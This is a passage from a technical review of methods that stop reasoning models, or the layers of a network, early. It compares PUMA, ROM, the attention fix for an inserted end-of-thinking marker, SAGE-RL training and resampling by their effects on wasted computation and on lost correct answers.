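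Agreement between layers can also help detect errors. Kaya and colleagues add up how far the network's final probabilities differ from those of each small classifier, and call the result confusion. Only 5.5% of VGG-16's errors had less confusion than an average correct prediction, while 24% had more confidence than an average correct prediction, so confusion is the better warning sign. Computing it requires a full pass, though, and it doesn't show which earlier answer to restore. Disagreement among a chain's forced answers could give a similar warning, but the model would have to generate those answers.

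### Stopping when the reasoning repeats itself

PUMA looks for repetition in the text before it checks the answer:

1. A small embedding model turns each reasoning step into a vector and compares it with the vector of the previous step. A similarity above 0.35 marks the step as redundant.
2. At a redundant step, the model gives a trial answer, and PUMA calculates its confidence.
3. At the next redundant step, the model gives another. PUMA ends the chain if the two answers match, the first had a confidence above 0.98, and confidence has not fallen by more than 0.03.
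4. In chains of more than 50 steps, a run of redundant steps can end the reasoning under a weaker confidence requirement.

The researchers trained the embedding model to separate steps that make progress from steps that restate earlier ones, because a step can share a topic with an earlier one and still advance the solution. When they removed the redundancy check and tested the answer at every step, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 56.1%. A confident, stable answer is therefore not enough to show that the model has finished.

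PUMA saved an average of 26.2% of tokens across five models, roughly half of the 41–52% that the model generates after first reaching its final answer.

PUMA's effect on harm is less clear. Average accuracy rose slightly in all three models in the table, and the researchers suggest that PUMA sometimes stops a chain before it drifts to a wrong answer. But the average gives every benchmark equal weight, including the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. The DeepSeek model's gain of 2.2 points comes entirely from AIME, where it solved the equivalent of four more problems. All three models scored slightly lower with PUMA on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the two largest benchmarks.

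There is also reason to expect a repetition detector to have little effect on harm. A model that repeats its solution wastes tokens, but a model that abandons it usually writes something new, such as the false claim about the missing bricks. The detector can prevent that error only if the model repeats itself first.

A natural counterpart in looped transformers would be to stop when another pass hardly changes the state. In InfiLoop, this would save computation but not improve accuracy, because solved grids already stay solved on further passes.

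### Detectors that read internal states

*ROM* takes its stopping signal from the model's internal vectors. The researchers first trained a simple classifier on layer 32 of Qwen3-8B, using the 20 tokens before and after the end of the first correct solution in 61 chains. The classifier distinguished tokens before that point from tokens after it with 85.9% accuracy.

Several controls tested whether the classifier was picking up position or wording instead of correctness. A classifier given only each token's position did no better than chance, and one given only the words reached 63.4%. The most informative control compared the ends of right and wrong solutions, which use similar closing phrases. The average score was 0.80 after right solutions and 0.36 after wrong ones.

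Bulut's results showed that a detector may only be recognising easy problems, so it also needs testing within a single question. ROM includes 11 chains in which the model first failed and then succeeded on the same problem. In these chains, a classifier trained to separate right from wrong endings ranked a right ending above a wrong one 85% of the time. This result is encouraging, but 11 chains is a small sample.

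The full system uses a larger detector that scores every token while the model writes. When the score passes 0.5, the system goes back to the nearest sentence or line boundary, discards the text after it and prompts the model for a final answer.

In 273 of 284 training chains, the first attempt was correct, so a detector could learn to treat any second attempt as overthinking. The researchers added invented chains in which a wrong attempt precedes a right one. On 15 natural chains of this kind, the detector cut off the correction in 10 before the new training and in 2 after it.

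Across five models and five benchmarks, ROM shortened output by 28–77%, or 45% on average, and accuracy stayed level or rose in 22 of the 25 combinations. All chains had a limit of 8,192 tokens, which could favour ROM because a shorter chain is more likely to finish. Gemma-4-12B averaged 7,636 tokens on AIME 2025 without ROM, so many of its chains probably reached the limit.

The clearest evidence about harm comes from an easier benchmark, GSM8K, where Gemma's normal chains averaged only 2,095 tokens. ROM raised Gemma's accuracy from 92.5% to 98.0% on 1,319 questions. Accuracy changed by less than one point when the same request for an answer came after the full chain, so ROM's choice of stopping point must account for most of the gain. This means that stopping early gave the right answer, and continuing gave a wrong one, on more than 4% of the questions. Lucky guesses can't easily explain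 this, because the detector chooses its stopping point without knowing the right answer.

Some other gains were larger but were measured on fewer questions. Gemma gained 6.7 points on 100 problems from MATH-500 and 9.5 points on 70 questions from MMLU-Pro, and Qwen3-8B gained 6.7 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Over all five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 66.2% to 68.3%. The main results don't include counts of the answers ROM rescued or the corrections it cut off.

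The fragile-correctness experiment targeted harm directly by training linear probes on Gemma 4 12B to recognise moments when the current answer was right but the final one would be wrong. The training data came from 150 questions, with 10 chains per question and nine readings per chain. Only 1,085 of these 13,500 readings were examples of such moments.

The model lost a right answer on 14.9% of questions. Stopping when the probe fired raised accuracy on those questions by at most 5.2%, and by at most 8.3% on the stricter subset. If 5.2% means percentage points, the gain over all questions would be at most about 0.8 points, minus any losses on other questions where stopping early kept the model from correcting a wrong answer.

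ROM has to detect that the model has just finished a correct solution, while the future-loss probe also has to predict what the model will do next. No detector could predict this perfectly, because it depends partly on sampling. The prediction isn't strictly necessary, since stopping at a correct answer never lowers accuracy, but in the Gemma experiment, a probe for correctness alone raised accuracy slightly less than the future-loss probe did.

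The closest counterpart to ROM on the layer side is the decider in Fu and colleagues' looped model, which reads three layers to choose which tokens get a second pass. Both limit harm by withholding computation from predictions that are probably already right.

### Exits that don't end the reasoning

A forward pass that stops at layer 16 doesn't run the later layers, but a model can keep reasoning after its chain of thought is cut short. Some exit methods insert the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and the text the model generates after the marker can contain more reasoning.

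In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested DEER and Dynasor, which stops when trial answers taken at regular intervals agree. They looked for answers in which the model wrote the ‹/think› marker a second time, which suggests that it hadn't treated the inserted one as the end of its reasoning.

| Share of answers with a second marker (%) | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
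| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

The text before the second marker looked like ordinary reasoning and often included the word "wait". In R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, a second marker never appeared when the model ended its own reasoning. Second markers became more common as the exit removed more of the chain, reaching about 40% when it removed at least nine-tenths.

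A longer answer can cancel much of the saving from shorter reasoning. DEER shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning section by 44%, from 4,868 to 2,707 tokens, but the answer section grew from 636 to 2,282. In total, the model wrote only 9% fewer tokens.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the model gave the inserted marker too little attention. While the model generated its answer, they added a constant α to the marker's attention score in every head, which multiplies the marker's weight by e^α before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. With α = 4, a marker that had received 1% of a head's attention would receive about 36%.

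In R1-Distill-14B with DEER, this change cut the share of answers with a second marker from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the length of the answer section. Average accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. But the extra reasoning had been useful in some chains. Of the 99 MATH-500 answers that originally had a second marker, 91 were correct before the change and 79 after. Among the other 401, the number of correct answers rose by about 13.

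The continued reasoning therefore partly makes up for exits that come too soon, and an exit method's accuracy can depend on reasoning it was supposed to prevent. It also makes practical exits differ from oracle stopping. Caldarella and colleagues end each cut chain with an open box for the answer, which leaves the model little room to continue. Koh and colleagues found that a similar template shortened the answer section to 136 tokens and kept accuracy at 74.2%. A developer who inserts only the marker may get a different answer from the one measured under oracle stopping.

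### Training models to stop sooner

Developers can also train a model to end its chains earlier, without an exit rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers already discourages harm to some extent, because a chain that reaches krill and ends on herring gets no reward, just like a chain that never reached krill. But it doesn't discourage waste, since a chain that states krill early and repeats it for 5,000 tokens still gets the full reward.

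*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) changes the examples the model learns from. In normal training, the model writes a group of eight responses to each question. The paper's method, SAGE-RL, replaces two of them with responses from a search for efficient chains and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

One of the training methods SAGE-RL builds on, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the group average. If five of eight responses are right, the average is 0.625, so each right response scores 0.375 above it and each wrong one 0.625 below. A short right chain therefore gets no more reward than a long one. SAGE-RL favors short chains by making them more common among the responses that training reinforces. This change targets waste, and the ordinary reward still discourages lost answers.

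*Stop When Reasoning Converges* tests a more direct approach, training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to answer from the points that PUMA marked as redundant and rewarding both correctness and brevity. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 63.0% to 67.0%, with 35% fewer tokens. Standard GRPO reached 65.8% and slightly lengthened the chains, so most of the gain didn't depend on stopping sooner. The remaining 1.2 points again come from AIME, where the difference is two problems, and standard GRPO did better on the other two benchmarks.

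Caldarella and colleagues compare VL-Rethinker, whose training encourages reflection, with DualMind-VLM, whose training teaches it to choose whether to reason at all. DualMind-VLM wrote half as many lines and had a lower harmful rate (8.6% compared with 11.1%). Yet its accuracy was no higher (66.3% compared with 66.6%). It lost fewer right answers but also reached fewer, and shorter chains offer fewer chances for a lucky guess.

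Kaya and colleagues retrained the network with the errors of all six small classifiers added to the training objective, giving more weight to the later ones, so that every stage was trained to produce the right answer. In VGG-16, the accuracy of the sixth small classifier rose from 59.3% to 63.1%. The closest equivalent for a reasoning model is rewarding answers from partway through its chain of thought, since this also trains the intermediate answers and not only the last.

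### Removing the step that changed the answer

Exit rules discard everything after a certain point. Halawi and colleagues intervened more selectively by switching off five attention heads in GPT-J, which worked because the same heads copied false labels in many tasks.

A chain of thought has no fixed component of this kind. The harmful step may be a claim about bricks in one chain and an algebra mistake in another. The closest thing to a reusable target is the list of hesitation words. Penalizing those words helped a heavily compressed model but made almost no difference at full precision.

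For other errors, the counterpart of head ablation would be to find the harmful step, remove it and let the model continue from there. Forcing the model to answer before and after each line could locate the step where its answer changed. But this would flag corrections as well as steps where the model abandoned a correct answer, and the change alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The model would also have to rewrite everything after the deleted step, because the later text and its stored internal states depend on that step.

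Resampling does not require judging the step. The system would return to the point before the change, sample several continuations and take the most common final answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers and 70% of continuations end on krill. A vote over five continuations gives krill 84% of the time. If 40% end on krill, the vote gives krill 32% of the time.

Resampling therefore helps when the model lost the answer through an unlucky sample, and hurts when most continuations go wrong. The false labels in GPT-J's prompts resemble the second case, because the misleading cue is present on every attempt. Resampling could fix the brick example if the misreading was rare, but not if the model usually misreads that side of the wall. Chen and colleagues' method of selecting responses by deep-thinking ratio also relies on a vote, and it improved on an ordinary vote by less than one AIME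 problem.

ROM already removes a little text when it goes back to the last sentence boundary. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 90.7% with this step and 89.7% without it, a difference too small to measure reliably on 100 problems. After removing the text, ROM immediately prompts the model for an answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model reasons better after losing a misleading step.

Koh and colleagues raised attention to one token. A researcher could also use this approach in reverse, lowering attention to a suspect sentence while the model continues. This would be closer to head ablation than deleting the sentence would be, because it weakens the sentence's influence without changing the text. The researcher would still need a way to find the sentence.

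### The remedies side by side

In the table below, a dash means that none of the studies discussed here measured the effect.

| Remedy | Waste across layers | Harm across layers | Waste in chains | Harm in chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a confident answer | Halves computation on CIFAR-10 at little cost | Recovers about 2 of 16 lost points in VGG-16, but most of the backdoor's damage | Saves about 22% of tokens in two models, adds 31% in a third | No average gain in accuracy |
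| Check whether answers agree | No saving, because confusion needs the full pass | Flags likely errors without correcting them | Removes about half to nine-tenths of the chain | Lowers accuracy, severely in mathematics |
| Stop at repeated reasoning (PUMA) | – | – | Saves 26% of tokens | Small average gains that depend on a few AIME problems |
| Use a trained detector | TaH stops about 93% of tokens after one pass | TaH gains 3 to 4 points, partly from training | ROM shortens output by 45% | ROM gains 5.5 points for Gemma on GSM8K and up to 9.5 on smaller benchmarks, but lowers accuracy slightly in 3 of 25 combinations |
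| Train for earlier answers | Makes early exits more accurate | Raises VGG-16's accuracy by about 4 points | Saves 35% of tokens with PUMA's exit points | Little gain beyond ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Remove the source of the error | No saving | Removing five heads closes 39% of GPT-J's false-label gap | Penalizing hesitation words shortens chains | The penalty helps compressed models; deletion and resampling – |
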